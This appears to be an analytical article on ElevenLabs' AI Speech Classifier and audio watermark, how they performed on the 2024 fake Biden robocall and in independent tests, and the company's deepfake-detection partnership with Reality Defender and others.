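# ElevenLabs' AI Speech Classifier and its deepfake-detection partnerships

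## What the classifier detects, and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

ElevenLabs, founded in 2022, sells software that turns text into speech and clones voices. A customer types a script, picks a voice and gets a recording that can pass for a human speaker. The customer can use a voice from the company's library or upload a sample of a real person's voice to clone. The company also sells dubbing, music, sound effects and voice agents that answer calls. Publishers Weekly reported in early 2026 that ElevenLabs worked in 32 languages and that its latest funding round had valued it at $11 billion.

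ElevenLabs opened a public test version of its voice-cloning software in January 2023. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were sharing cloned celebrity voices reading racist and violent texts, including an imitation of the actor Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. The company put cloning behind a paywall so that each clone would be linked to a payment record, and promised a tool for checking suspicious clips. It released that tool, the AI Speech Classifier, in June 2023. Anyone can upload a recording for free, without an account, and receive an estimate of the probability that it came from ElevenLabs.

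In February 2024 ElevenLabs signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, a voluntary pledge that technology companies announced in Munich. ElevenLabs later reported the classifier as part of its work under the pledge.

### Traces of one company's software

Generated speech can contain regularities that a human voice in a real room does not produce. The component that converts the model's internal representation into sound may leave faint repeating patterns. High-frequency energy may fall off too evenly, or breaths may come at odd places. Most of these traces are too slight for a listener to notice. They depend on the generator's design and training data, so two companies' systems tend to leave different ones.

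A classifier learns such traces from examples. Its developers collect clips of known origin, some from the generator in question and the rest from other sources, and the model scores each clip between 0 and 1. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to move scores for the generator's clips towards 1 and scores for all other clips towards 0. After many rounds, the model responds to whatever separates the two groups. The developers don't have to specify the traces in advance, and often nobody can tell exactly which ones the model uses. ElevenLabs described them in its launch post only as "certain detectable characteristics".

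The AI Speech Classifier does source attribution, which means identifying the company whose system made a clip, but it can only identify ElevenLabs' audio. ElevenLabs acknowledged in 2023 that AI audio from other commercial and open-source models "remains undetected". People usually want a tool like this to tell them whether a recording is fake. General deepfake detection tries to do that by separating synthetic speech from human speech, whatever software made it.

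Suppose a reporter uploads a recording of a mayor apparently asking for a bribe, and the classifier returns 2%. The recording may be genuine. It may also be a fake made with another company's voice cloner or free software, in which case the low score is correct even though the mayor never said those words. Or ElevenLabs' software may have made the clip and the classifier missed it. A high score would be more useful to the reporter, but how much more depends on the error rates.

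### The accuracy figures

At launch, ElevenLabs said the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified audio and over 90% accurate on audio that had reverb or had gone through a codec (software that compresses sound for storage or transmission). It said that more processing lowers accuracy further and that mixing in other audio tracks also affects the result.

Few suspicious clips reach a checker straight from the generator, so the 99% figure doesn't apply to most of them. Social media sites compress uploads again, and phone lines, like those that carried the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, remove much of the high-frequency sound.

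Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also does not distinguish between ElevenLabs clips that the tool missed and other clips that it wrongly flagged. The launch post does not describe the test set, including the number of clips, the languages, or how much of the other audio came from rival generators. The last omission is serious because a rival's synthetic speech is probably harder to tell from ElevenLabs' own than an ordinary microphone recording is.

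ElevenLabs' later guide, *AI speech classifier* (2025), gives different figures for unmodified files, with 99% precision and 80% recall. Precision is the share of flagged clips that came from ElevenLabs, and recall is the share of ElevenLabs clips that the tool flags. By these figures, the classifier misses one in five ElevenLabs clips even when the files are unmodified. The guide gives no figures for compressed or otherwise altered audio.

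An 80% recall is hard to reconcile with the 99% accuracy ElevenLabs reported in 2023. If half the test clips came from ElevenLabs, 99% precision and 80% recall would give an overall accuracy of about 90%, and 99% accuracy would require a recall of at least 98%. ElevenLabs may have tested on a different mix the second time or set a stricter threshold to avoid false accusations, or the classifier may have got worse at recognising the company's newer voices. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

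Precision depends on what share of the tested clips came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs does not state that share for its 99% figure, so this example assumes it was half. Out of 1,000 ElevenLabs clips, the tool flags 800. For those 800 to make up 99% of all flags, the tool must also have flagged about 8 of the 1,000 other clips, which is a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

If a newsroom runs 10,000 clips through the tool, 100 of them from ElevenLabs, the tool flags 80 of the 100 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags about 0.8% of the other 9,900, or about 80 clips. Half of the 160 flags are therefore wrong, and precision falls from 99% to about 50% even though the tool hasn't changed.

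The result depends heavily on the assumed share of ElevenLabs clips in the test set. If that share were only a tenth, the same published precision and recall would imply a false-alarm rate near 0.09%. The newsroom would see about 9 false flags, and precision would be close to 90%. An outsider who doesn't know the real share cannot tell which case applies. A flag is much more reliable for a reporter with one clip and independent reasons to suspect ElevenLabs than for a platform that scans everything, because the reporter's clip is much more likely to be from ElevenLabs in the first place.

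The tool also uses only the first minute of an upload, according to ElevenLabs' 2025 *AI Speech Classifier* page. So a cloned sentence in the sixth minute of an interview doesn't affect the score unless the user cuts out that passage and uploads it separately.

### The gap that Eleven v3 opened

A trained classifier can recognise only traces that resemble those in its training data. When ElevenLabs releases a new speech model, the traces may change, and the classifier then needs retraining. This seems to have happened with Eleven v3, one of the company's newest speech models, which became available to developers in August 2025, according to ElevenLabs' *Changelog* (2025). On the classifier's page, ElevenLabs warned that the tool "does not reliably classify" v3 audio and asked people to report worrying content instead. The 2025 guide, which gave the 99% and 80% figures, had no such warning.

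In 2026 ElevenLabs described the classifier on a help page as a legacy tool that works only with older text-to-speech models, but it has not retired the tool. In November 2026 ElevenLabs extended it to video files, where it checks the audio track. That month, visitors to ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* page could still use the tool without logging in, and could see which voices in the company's library were closest to the one in their clip.

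By then, ElevenLabs had removed the v3 warning from that page. It may have retrained the classifier or only redesigned the page. A redesign seems more likely, because *Audio detector*, ElevenLabs' November documentation, still called the classifier a legacy tool and repeated the 99% and 80% figures. Visitors have little reason to rely on the classifier for audio from v3 or from Eleven v4, the model ElevenLabs now recommends in Studio, its editing software.

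### Watermarking and the Audio Detector

In June 2026 ElevenLabs began watermarking its audio with SynthID, a technology from Google DeepMind. InfoQ (2026) had reported in May that Google named ElevenLabs among the companies adopting SynthID, and *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* (Sood, 2026) covered the move on 26 June. ElevenLabs introduced a second free tool, the Audio Detector, alongside the watermark.

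The company had legal as well as reputational reasons. In its announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher pointed to the growing number of jurisdictions that require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. One of them is the European Union. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *The EU AI Act's transparency rules are now live* (2026), the transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

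SynthID consists of two neural networks, as Google DeepMind described it in 2024. One adds the mark and the other finds it. For a clip from ElevenLabs the process runs like this:

1. A user asks for speech, and the software adds a quiet pattern to the audio as it generates it. The pattern sits at frequencies where the speech itself covers it, since the ear is poor at picking out a faint sound beside a loud one of similar pitch. Each file gets its own pattern.
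2. The user downloads the clip and posts it somewhere. The pattern is part of the sound, so it stays in the file when someone converts the format or strips the metadata.
3. Another person, signed in to an ElevenLabs account, uploads the clip to the Audio Detector, which scans it for the pattern.
4. If the scan finds no watermark, the Audio Detector runs the AI Speech Classifier on the same file. A positive result from either method produces a positive verdict.

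The training method is clearer for a different watermark, AudioSeal. In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues describe training the network that embeds the mark together with the network that detects it. One training goal, modelled on the way loud sounds mask quiet ones, limits how audible the mark is. Another improves the detector's ability to locate the mark, down to individual samples of the audio signal. Google DeepMind likewise described SynthID as able to scan different points of a track, which helps when only part of a recording is synthetic.

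On 17 November 2026 ElevenLabs opened a test version of a service that lets other software check files for the watermark, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), a feed that reproduces the company's notes. A successful check can return the product and model that made the clip, the time of generation and a unique identifier, but never the prompt or the account. ElevenLabs' own systems can trace content back to the user who generated it, Fletcher wrote.

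A detected watermark is better evidence than a high classifier score because ordinary speech would not normally contain the pattern, but it is hard to say how much better. Citing the company's own benchmarks, Fletcher reported a high detection rate, few false positives, and marks that survive compression, trimming and changes of speed, but gave no percentages. Google is more cautious about SynthID in general. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cited Google's guidance that no signal is completely robust, that heavy editing can weaken the mark, and that in very rare cases a detector can respond to audio that never had one.

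When a clip carries no watermark, the Audio Detector falls back on the classifier alone, which can produce the same false alarms as the older tool in the newsroom example. Anyone acting on a positive verdict therefore needs to know whether it came from the watermark or the classifier.

### What the watermark leaves out

ElevenLabs did not watermark any audio before June 2026. A clip made with Eleven v3 in the autumn of 2025 therefore has no watermark, and the classifier was unreliable on audio from that model. Only a retrained classifier could help detect such a clip now, because improvements to the watermark don't affect audio that already exists.

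After June, ElevenLabs extended watermarking in stages. Its help page *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, from the summer of 2026, listed all text to speech by free users and some paid features. The company planned to add every subscription tier, along with music, sound effects and dubbing, during July. It is unclear whether it finished on schedule. A later version of the page still describes the July expansion in the future tense, and the November documentation gives no completion date. That documentation makes no exception for paying customers, however, which suggests that the expansion went ahead. ElevenLabs says it generally does not watermark audio from other companies' models offered on its platform.

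Users must sign in, but a free account is enough. The bigger inconvenience for anyone checking a clip is that tools from companies sharing the same watermarking technology do not all detect each other's marks. ElevenLabs confirmed on its help site that the Audio Detector does not detect SynthID marks from Google, Nvidia or OpenAI. In August 2026, ElevenLabs also told users in *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* that Google's checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome could not yet detect ElevenLabs' marks.

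Google then opened a separate checking site, the SynthID Detector, to the general public on 6 October. It accepts audio and detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Apple is due to join them. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page lists the same five companies but not ElevenLabs, although Google had counted ElevenLabs among SynthID's adopters in May. In late November, ElevenLabs still wrote that no other platform could detect its watermarks. If Google's site finds no watermark in a clip, that is therefore no evidence either way about whether ElevenLabs' software made it.

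By then ElevenLabs had also dropped the name SynthID from several of its help pages. On one page, it had explained what SynthID was and described the partnership with Google. In the later version it refers only to "watermarking", though the page's web address still contains "synth-id". It also removed the sentence about Google's tools from *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*. The company gives no reason for the edits. It may have wanted plainer wording, or to stop users from trying Google's tools on its audio, or it may have changed the underlying technology. The revised pages still give June 2026 as the start date for all ElevenLabs watermarks, which is weak evidence that the wording changed rather than the system.

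## The fake Biden robocall and other outside uses of the classifier

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there got a phone call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told Democrats to save their votes for November. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million over the calls. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a calling company placed 9,581 of them for him. Several people ran recordings of the call through the AI Speech Classifier, and the man who made the audio later explained how he did it. This makes the robocall a rare case in which outsiders can check the tool's scores against a known answer.

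### One call, two scores

Bloomberg got a recording from the New Hampshire attorney general's office the next day and tried to identify the software that made it. The classifier returned a probability of 2%, according to *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). Other detection tools identified the call as a deepfake but could not name the generator.

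The trade outlet Biometric Update took the 2% as a sign that the call might not be AI-generated. Its article *Deepfake voice attacks are here to put detection to the real-world test* compared the score with an 80% from the detection company Clarity and said no one knew whether the voice belonged to an actor or a machine. But Clarity had estimated whether the call was a deepfake made with any software, so both scores could have been right if the call was faked with software from a company other than ElevenLabs.

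Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, named the generator that week. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) describes the method. Pindrop's software filtered silence, noise and music out of a 39-second recording, reduced the sampling rate to 8 kHz, about what a phone line carries, and cut the audio into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds. It gave each segment a score from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the score dropped below Pindrop's threshold of 0.3 and stayed there.

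To identify the generator, Pindrop used a neural network to condense the audio into a "fakeprint", a list of numbers that preserves the traces that distinguish machine speech from human speech. Pindrop compared it with 122 text-to-speech systems and reported a 99% likelihood that the call came from ElevenLabs or from a system using similar components. Later accounts tended to omit the possibility that it came from a similar system.

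Pindrop then ran the audio through ElevenLabs' classifier, which returned 84%. Bloomberg tried Pindrop's cleaned copy and also got 84%. Because Bloomberg used the same file and tool, its result confirms that Pindrop reported the score correctly but adds no new evidence about the source. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, also ran a copy through the classifier and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made it. Bloomberg did not report a score for Lyu's test or say which copy he used.

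It is unclear from the published details whether Pindrop's cleaning accounts for the whole jump from 2% to 84%. The 155 segments of 250 milliseconds add up to 38.75 seconds, almost the full length of the clip. Either the filter removed very little, the segments overlapped, or the 39 seconds were what remained after cleaning. Pindrop may also have started from a better recording than the attorney general's.

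### Confirmation, and a second 2%

On 23 February 2024 Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans, said publicly that he had made the audio with ElevenLabs. He gave CNN text messages and payment records to support his account, according to Tolan, de Puy Kamp and Lah in *How a magician who has never voted found himself at the center*. ElevenLabs has said it deactivated the account associated with the call, which strongly supports Carpenter's story because the company can trace audio to the user who generated it. The FCC also named ElevenLabs' software in its order, but the order does not further confirm this because it cited Pindrop's post and an NBC News interview with Carpenter on this point.

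The 2% score was therefore a miss. Carpenter showed NBC how he had made the clip, and his original appeared to be higher quality than the call voters heard, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*. A classifier score for that original would show how much the phone call had lowered the score, but nobody seems to have published one.

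In March the fact-checking site PolitiFact tried four free tools on a copy from the attorney general's office. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, reported these results:

| Tool | Result for the robocall |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' AI Speech Classifier | 2%, "very unlikely" to be from ElevenLabs |
| AI or Not | "Likely human" |
| PlayHT's classifier | Error message at every upload |
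| DeepFake-O-Meter, from Lyu's laboratory | 69.7% likelihood of being AI-generated |

Tuquero ran the classifier on 15 March, three weeks after Carpenter came forward and nearly two months after ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings. By then the clip was probably the best known that ElevenLabs' software had ever produced, but the classifier still failed to detect it. ElevenLabs did not reply to PolitiFact's questions.

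The 69.7% was the best of the four results, though it may have been partly luck. When the German broadcaster DW tried the DeepFake-O-Meter in August 2025 for *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*, the site offered six audio models, and their scores for a single clip sometimes ranged from 0.1% to 99%.

### What a phone call does to the traces

A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. A traditional phone call uses 8,000 samples a second, so it loses everything above 4 kHz, including much of the energy in sounds such as "s" and "f". Balasubramaniyan said the robocall's artefacts were strongest in words rich in such sounds, like "preference" and "difference".

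Compression removes more of the sound, because a speech codec saves space by storing only an approximation of the voice. It keeps what a listener needs to follow the words and drops fine detail, where many of a generator's traces are. The codec also adds artefacts of its own. A voicemail system may compress the call again, and so may whoever saves and emails the file. In this case, the calling company had also added a final sentence that was not in the imitation Biden voice.

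Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten other detectors. All ten did well on clean audio, most of them almost perfectly, but compression lowered their accuracy considerably even when the sound quality stayed high. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) also found that three general detectors consistently gave high fake scores to genuine speech after heavy compression, including an 8 kHz phone codec. A general detector may mistake the codec's artefacts for a synthesiser's, whereas a classifier that looks for one company's traces is more likely to find nothing.

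Still, lost frequencies can't fully explain the 2%. Pindrop deliberately worked at 8 kHz and identified the right generator, and ElevenLabs' own tool reached 84% on a copy that also came from a phone recording, so enough of the traces had survived the call. More likely, noise and codec artefacts hid them from a model trained on too few phone recordings. ElevenLabs could have addressed this in training. When Li and colleagues retrained one detector on distorted examples, including compressed ones, its accuracy improved most on compressed audio.

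### The small print and the score

ElevenLabs could fairly answer that it warned in its launch post that processing lowers accuracy. A recorded phone call is heavily processed, and no detector works equally well on all audio.

That defence is weaker than it looks, because the post would have led a careful reader to expect only reduced accuracy. According to Murphy and colleagues, a moderator on ElevenLabs' Discord support channel indicated that the classifier can't detect the company's own audio at all unless it gets the raw file. The 84% score suggests that this was too pessimistic, but someone with a voicemail recording still needed to know that the tool might well fail on it, and that warning belonged next to the score.

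ElevenLabs described the classifier less carefully on the tool's own page than in the launch post. In August 2025 the page invited visitors to upload a sample and learn "the probability of it being AI generated", which is more than the classifier can determine. The page included a warning about the Eleven v3 model but none about compressed or noisy recordings. By November 2026 ElevenLabs had corrected the page to say that the tool estimates the probability that ElevenLabs' technology generated the clip, but the page still had no warning about processed audio.

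The larger problem was that "2%, very unlikely" reads as a finding, when the classifier should have returned an inconclusive result for this recording. Another tool, AI Voice Detector, returned inconclusive results for 32 clips in a 2024 NPR test carried by Michigan Public (2024). By the time Li and colleagues tested ElevenLabs' detector, it had five labels, with "Uncertain" in the middle and the label PolitiFact's upload had received at the bottom.

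### Why a high score is worth more than a low one

The classifier gives a high score only if it finds something that resembles the traces ElevenLabs' tools leave in audio. A low score can mean that the traces were never there or that a phone line or editing removed them.

Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 50% chance that an unmodified clip came from ElevenLabs. With the company's 80% recall and the false-alarm rate of about 0.8% estimated earlier, a flag raises that probability to 99%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 17%.

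Suppose the clip is a phone recording and recall on such recordings is 20%, a figure invented for the example. If false alarms stay as rare as before, a flag still raises the probability to about 96%. If the clip isn't flagged, the probability falls to 45%, so the reporter has learned almost nothing. The assumption about false alarms may not hold, because phone codecs made other detectors flag genuine speech. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for ElevenLabs' classifier on phone audio.

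### A staged result in July 2024

People who trust a high score from the classifier can also be fooled by a fake one. On 22 July 2024, the day after he withdrew from the presidential race, Biden phoned in to an event at Kamala Harris's campaign headquarters. A video on X appeared to show someone uploading a recording of the call to the AI Speech Classifier and getting the result "very likely". In the caption, the poster accused the White House of faking the call with ElevenLabs.

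The video had more than 8.1 million views by 24 July, when DW published its *Fact check* (2024). DW ran the same segment of the call through the classifier and got 2%. ElevenLabs explained on X that the user had tested a different clip from the one viewers heard. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, repeated the check with the classifier and a model from his company, GetReal Labs, and neither found signs of AI. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2024), Farid called this kind of abuse "fairly predictable".

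The genuine call got 2%, the same score the fake robocall had got in January and March. Both were phone calls, so DW's score was weak evidence for the same reason as Bloomberg's. DW had stronger evidence from a second detection tool, made by the nonprofit TrueMedia, which also found little sign of AI, and from a longer video of the event, which showed Biden staying on the line and answering Harris. DW's rerun did expose the video showing the classifier result as a fabrication, because the real audio did not produce that result. Anyone could have run the same check in a minute, but most of the 8.1 million views presumably came from people who didn't.

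### Operation Undercut

In November 2024 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future described a Russian influence campaign that used AI voiceovers to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Recorded Future attributed the campaign, which it called Operation Undercut, to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company. In a sample of 400 social media accounts, its analysts found 1,190 videos with 233 different scripts. Some videos had human narrators, and many had synthetic voices speaking Russian, English, German, Polish, French or Turkish.

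Recorded Future's *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) states in its key findings that the videos were "very likely produced using several commercial AI tools, including ElevenLabs", but a later page says only "likely". That page links to the AI Speech Classifier, which suggests that the analysts used it, though they reported no score or number of matching clips.

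The classifier is better suited to this kind of attribution than to debunking. The analysts didn't need a verdict on every video, and misses would have done little harm, because a few solid matches are enough to show that a campaign used ElevenLabs. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, checking 233 voiceovers would produce about two false matches even if none of them came from ElevenLabs. Unfortunately, Recorded Future left out the number of matches, so readers can't tell whether it found one or two, which would prove little, or thirty, which would be convincing.

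### Independent tests

The earliest outside test came within weeks of the launch. For *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), Farid's research group took 50 real clips and 50 ElevenLabs clips, then added noise and varying levels of compression. The classifier identified all 100 correctly, while the group's own detector averaged 95.8%. The classifier did not flag synthetic speech from two other sources, Uberduck and WaveFake. The researchers counted this as an error, although it is the correct result for a tool designed to detect only ElevenLabs audio.

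The recall ElevenLabs published later was lower than its 2023 accuracy figure, and the gap is unexplained. If the classifier had caught only 80% of ElevenLabs clips in 2023, it would have had about a 1 in 70,000 chance of catching all 50 in this test. The lower recall therefore probably reflects a later change in the tool, the voices or the test clips.

Li and colleagues ran the most systematic test, first published in March 2025. The tool they tested must have been the classifier, although they describe it as a watermark detector, because ElevenLabs did not watermark its audio until 2026. They generated ten ElevenLabs clips for each of 18 kinds of distortion at each level of severity and counted any result below "Likely" as a failure. The classifier performed well overall, and most failures occurred when the audio was badly degraded. However, one common kind of edit got past it at every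 level of severity.

Li and colleagues applied each distortion separately, whereas a recorded phone call combines several, which may explain why their results seem inconsistent with the robocall. They also tested only ten clips per setting, so a single miss changes the result by ten percentage points. Because every clip came from ElevenLabs, the test doesn't measure how often the tool wrongly flags other audio.

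The newer Audio Detector seems to have no publicly available independent error rate. In August 2026 the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS ran 243 tests of detection tools from 13 AI companies, including ElevenLabs. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one detector recognised every image made by its own company's generator. Only Indicator's members can read the full results.

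## The partnership with Reality Defender

A low score from the AI Speech Classifier does not rule out that another company's software faked a clip. On 18 July 2024, six months after the fake Biden robocall, ElevenLabs announced a partnership with Reality Defender, a New York company that works on this wider problem and sells deepfake detection to governments and large companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024), the deal gave Reality Defender access to ElevenLabs' data and models so that it could improve its own detectors.

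The companies have published few terms. TechSpot reported that, according to an ElevenLabs spokesperson, no money was involved. In its announcement, ElevenLabs offered its "proprietary models and methods" but gave no end date and did not commit either company to publishing results. Nothing in the announcement makes the arrangement exclusive.

What ElevenLabs got in return is less clear. Reality Defender co-founder Shahriyari wrote in *Expanding Audio Detection with ElevenLabs* that the two companies would also work together to prevent misuse of ElevenLabs' technology, but did not explain how. TechSpot took the deal to mean that ElevenLabs could use Reality Defender's tools for this purpose.

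Early access to models may be the most important part of the partnership. Regan wrote in *Why Reality Defender Partners with Generative AI Companies* that generative AI partners let Reality Defender analyse their models before public release. Regan named ElevenLabs and Respeecher, another voice-cloning company, as partners, but did not name any specific unreleased model.

### Why a detector needs a generator's output

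Reality Defender's software estimates whether a clip is synthetic, whatever program made it. It should therefore flag fakes that ElevenLabs' classifier is not designed to catch, such as those made with a rival's voice cloner. Customers who upload a file get one of three verdicts, "Authentic", "Suspicious" or "Manipulated", according to Reality Defender's *Screen incoming media for AI manipulation*.

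Such a detector learns from labelled examples, as the classifier does, but it needs them from many generators. It may mistake a new speech model's output for human speech until its developers get samples and retrain it. If they can't get samples until the model's public release, fraudsters can use the new voices before the detector is retrained.

*Speech DF Arena*, a comparison of 15 deepfake detectors on 14 speech datasets, found that many had high error rates on data unlike their training material. In *AUDDT*, another benchmark, a widely used detector did well on conventional fakes but much worse on newer, higher-quality ones and on languages it had not been trained on.

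Reality Defender's researchers tried to make a detector less dependent on known generators. *Learn from Real* (Zhu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, which first trains only on human speech to learn how a person's manner of speaking, including emotion and accent, tends to go with the words. It then learns to separate real from fake speech using labelled examples, including fakes made with eight methods.

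Zhu and colleagues then tested the system on 16 methods not used in its training. Its equal error rate was about 5.5%, meaning that at one threshold it missed about 5.5% of fakes and wrongly flagged the same share of real clips. On a separate collection of recordings of celebrities and politicians, the rate was 10.8%. Some compression codecs raised the main error measure to three to five times its level on clean audio.

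Even on clean audio, one unfamiliar voice cloner, YourTTS, caused far more errors than the other 15 methods. A detector can therefore work well on most new generators and still often miss speech from one, which is a good reason to get samples directly from a company as widely used as ElevenLabs.

The contest entry was a single research system, whereas Reality Defender's commercial service runs several models on each file. If one model misses a fake, another may catch it, provided they rely on different traces. But models trained on the same clips can miss the same fakes, so adding more models doesn't replace examples from the generator missing from their training data.

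### The results published in 2025

In March 2025 Shahriyari reported on the partnership in a post that ElevenLabs republished in *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender*. Reality Defender had added more than 295 hours of ElevenLabs speech to its training data, about 20% of the total. If that percentage also refers to hours, the training data totaled roughly 1,500 hours.

Shahriyari also reported a "tenfold improvement in data generation efficiency". According to the post, ElevenLabs' interface was so easy to use that Reality Defender could generate and process clips at least ten times faster than with other voice platforms. The figure describes how quickly staff could make training material, which may help them respond to new models, but it doesn't measure how many fakes the detector catches.

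The partnership also extended detection to more languages and accents, with eight languages supported and more in development. ElevenLabs' own software covered 29 languages when the deal began, according to AI Foundation's *ElevenLabs and Reality Defender Partner on AI Safety Initiative*. The detector may also have worked in the other 21, but the AUDDT results suggest it would be risky to assume it worked equally well in them.

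All these figures describe what went into the detector. The post calls the improvement in accuracy "transformative" but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, before or after. The obvious test would be to train the detector with and without the 295 hours, then try both versions on ElevenLabs clips that were in neither training set. Zhu and colleagues had published a similar comparison, in which adding artificially distorted clips to the training data cut their system's equal error rate from 7.1% to 3.6% on one test set. Neither company seems to have published such a result for the ElevenLabs data.

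It is also uncertain whether the detector covers ElevenLabs' newer voices. The 2025 post refers to data from "existing and future models" and to full integration with all of ElevenLabs' voice models. But Eleven v3 reached developers five months later, and neither company appears to have confirmed since then that the detector works on v3 or v4. Confirmation would be especially useful for v3 clips from before June 2026, which ElevenLabs' own tools can't reliably detect.

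### An outside test in 2026

In May 2026, the voice-evaluation company Podonos published an independent test, the *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*. It used 4,524 short English clips, half real and half synthetic, with the fakes coming from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs. Reality Defender correctly classified 71.3% of the clips it accepted. It rejected 17.2% of all the clips, including every one shorter than a second and a half.

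Most of its errors were false alarms. According to the June update, Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, it missed 3.6% of the fakes but flagged 53.7% of the real recordings. At these error rates, if a clip has a 50% chance of being fake, a flag raises that probability only to about 64%, while a clean result lowers it to about 7%. With ElevenLabs' classifier, by contrast, low scores are the weak evidence.

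There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, Reality Defender's service has a middle verdict, "Suspicious", while the benchmark allows only "real" or "fake". If Podonos counted "Suspicious" as fake, some of the false alarms were recordings the service was only unsure about. Second, Podonos has worked with Resemble AI, the company that came first in May. Still, unusually difficult audio is unlikely to explain the gap, because none of the other commercial detectors in the June table flagged more than 6.2% of the same real recordings.

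The benchmark can't show how well Reality Defender detects ElevenLabs audio, because Podonos does not publish results by generator. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, calculated that Reality Defender made 1,076 errors on 3,745 clips. Together with the published error rates, this implies about 67 missed fakes. If the 25 generators supplied equal numbers of clips, ElevenLabs would account for about 75 of the fakes in that set, so its clips could make up most of the misses or none of them.

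Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, a competitor that led the table in October. They repeat Reality Defender's spring figures unchanged, including the processing time, so Podonos probably had not retested it.

### Loccus and UC Berkeley

ElevenLabs had already announced a collaboration with Loccus, a smaller company that made voice-authentication and deepfake-detection software. It promised ethical standards for audio AI and tools for detecting synthetic speech, and invited other AI laboratories and academics to join. It did not mention sharing data or models in the announcement, and gave no schedule or measure of success.

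On 25 July 2024, a week after the Reality Defender deal, the call-security company Hiya announced that it had bought Loccus and was selling its technology as Hiya AI Voice Detection. The announcement doesn't mention Loccus's collaboration with ElevenLabs, and it is unclear whether any joint work continued.

Loccus' technology did reach the public, though. In October 2024, shortly before the US election, Hiya (2024) released a free Chrome extension that checks voices in online audio and video. By October 2026, Hiya's detector was 99.14% accurate on the Podonos clips it accepted, based on predictions Hiya submitted itself. It is unknown how much of that performance comes from Loccus, let alone from ElevenLabs.

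Even less is public about ElevenLabs' research work with UC Berkeley's School of Information, and no terms or results of a formal collaboration seem to be public. The school's best-documented work on ElevenLabs audio is the 2023 study by Hany Farid's group. According to UC Berkeley, three students, Romit Barua, Gautham Koorma and Sarah Barrington, began that research as their final master's project. They published their methods and error rates, which gave outsiders more to check than either commercial partnership did. But researchers don't need a partnership with ElevenLabs to use its clips in a study.

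### Who could use the improved detector

In 2024 ElevenLabs said the partnership would benefit Reality Defender's clients, "including governments and international enterprises". A voter who received a suspicious call could not simply upload it to Reality Defender, nor could a local newspaper without a contract.

The nonprofit TrueMedia, whose detector DW had used on Biden's genuine call, may have provided an indirect route. It opened its free service to everyone in September 2024. GeekWire reported that the service drew on existing detection tools, and the software directory There's An AI For That lists Reality Defender among TrueMedia's partners. It is unknown whether the version TrueMedia used had been trained on ElevenLabs' data. The route closed soon after the election. TrueMedia announced in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) that access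 would end on 13 January.

Reality Defender introduced its own free access in August 2025, nine months after the US election. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender expands access to deepfake detection with new API, SDK* reported that users got 50 free checks a month. The company aimed the offer at developers who could connect the detector to their own software, though a newsroom with a programmer could also have used it.

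The free plan at first covered audio and images. Reality Defender limited it to images on 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, according to an update to Colman's *Reality Defender Launches Free Access to Deepfake Detection API*. Audio now requires a paid plan or a trial arranged through the sales team. The cheapest listed plan with audio costs $399 and includes 1,000 checks. Reality Defender also offers an annual subscription on AWS Marketplace for $10,800. These prices are manageable for a bank but harder to justify for a local newsroom that gets a few suspicious recordings a year.

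In its 2026 account of its election work, *Strengthening and protecting elections*, ElevenLabs promised to train members of Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations, to use the AI Speech Classifier and other detection tools. It listed Reality Defender under its work on the US midterms and described that company's tools as "used by large enterprises and governments".

### Sharing with one specialist

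There is a sensible case for the deal. ElevenLabs knows its own models, but it has little commercial reason to build and maintain a detector for everyone else's. A specialist can combine ElevenLabs' clips with those of other generators and sell one tool that covers them all. Reality Defender has since made similar agreements with PlayAI (Biometric Update, *Deepfake detection partnerships span AI, academia, C-suite and celebrity content*) and Hume AI (Biometric Update, *Reality Defender partners with Hume AI for early access*). Keeping the detector private also improves security, because criminals can't easily practise against a detector they can't access.

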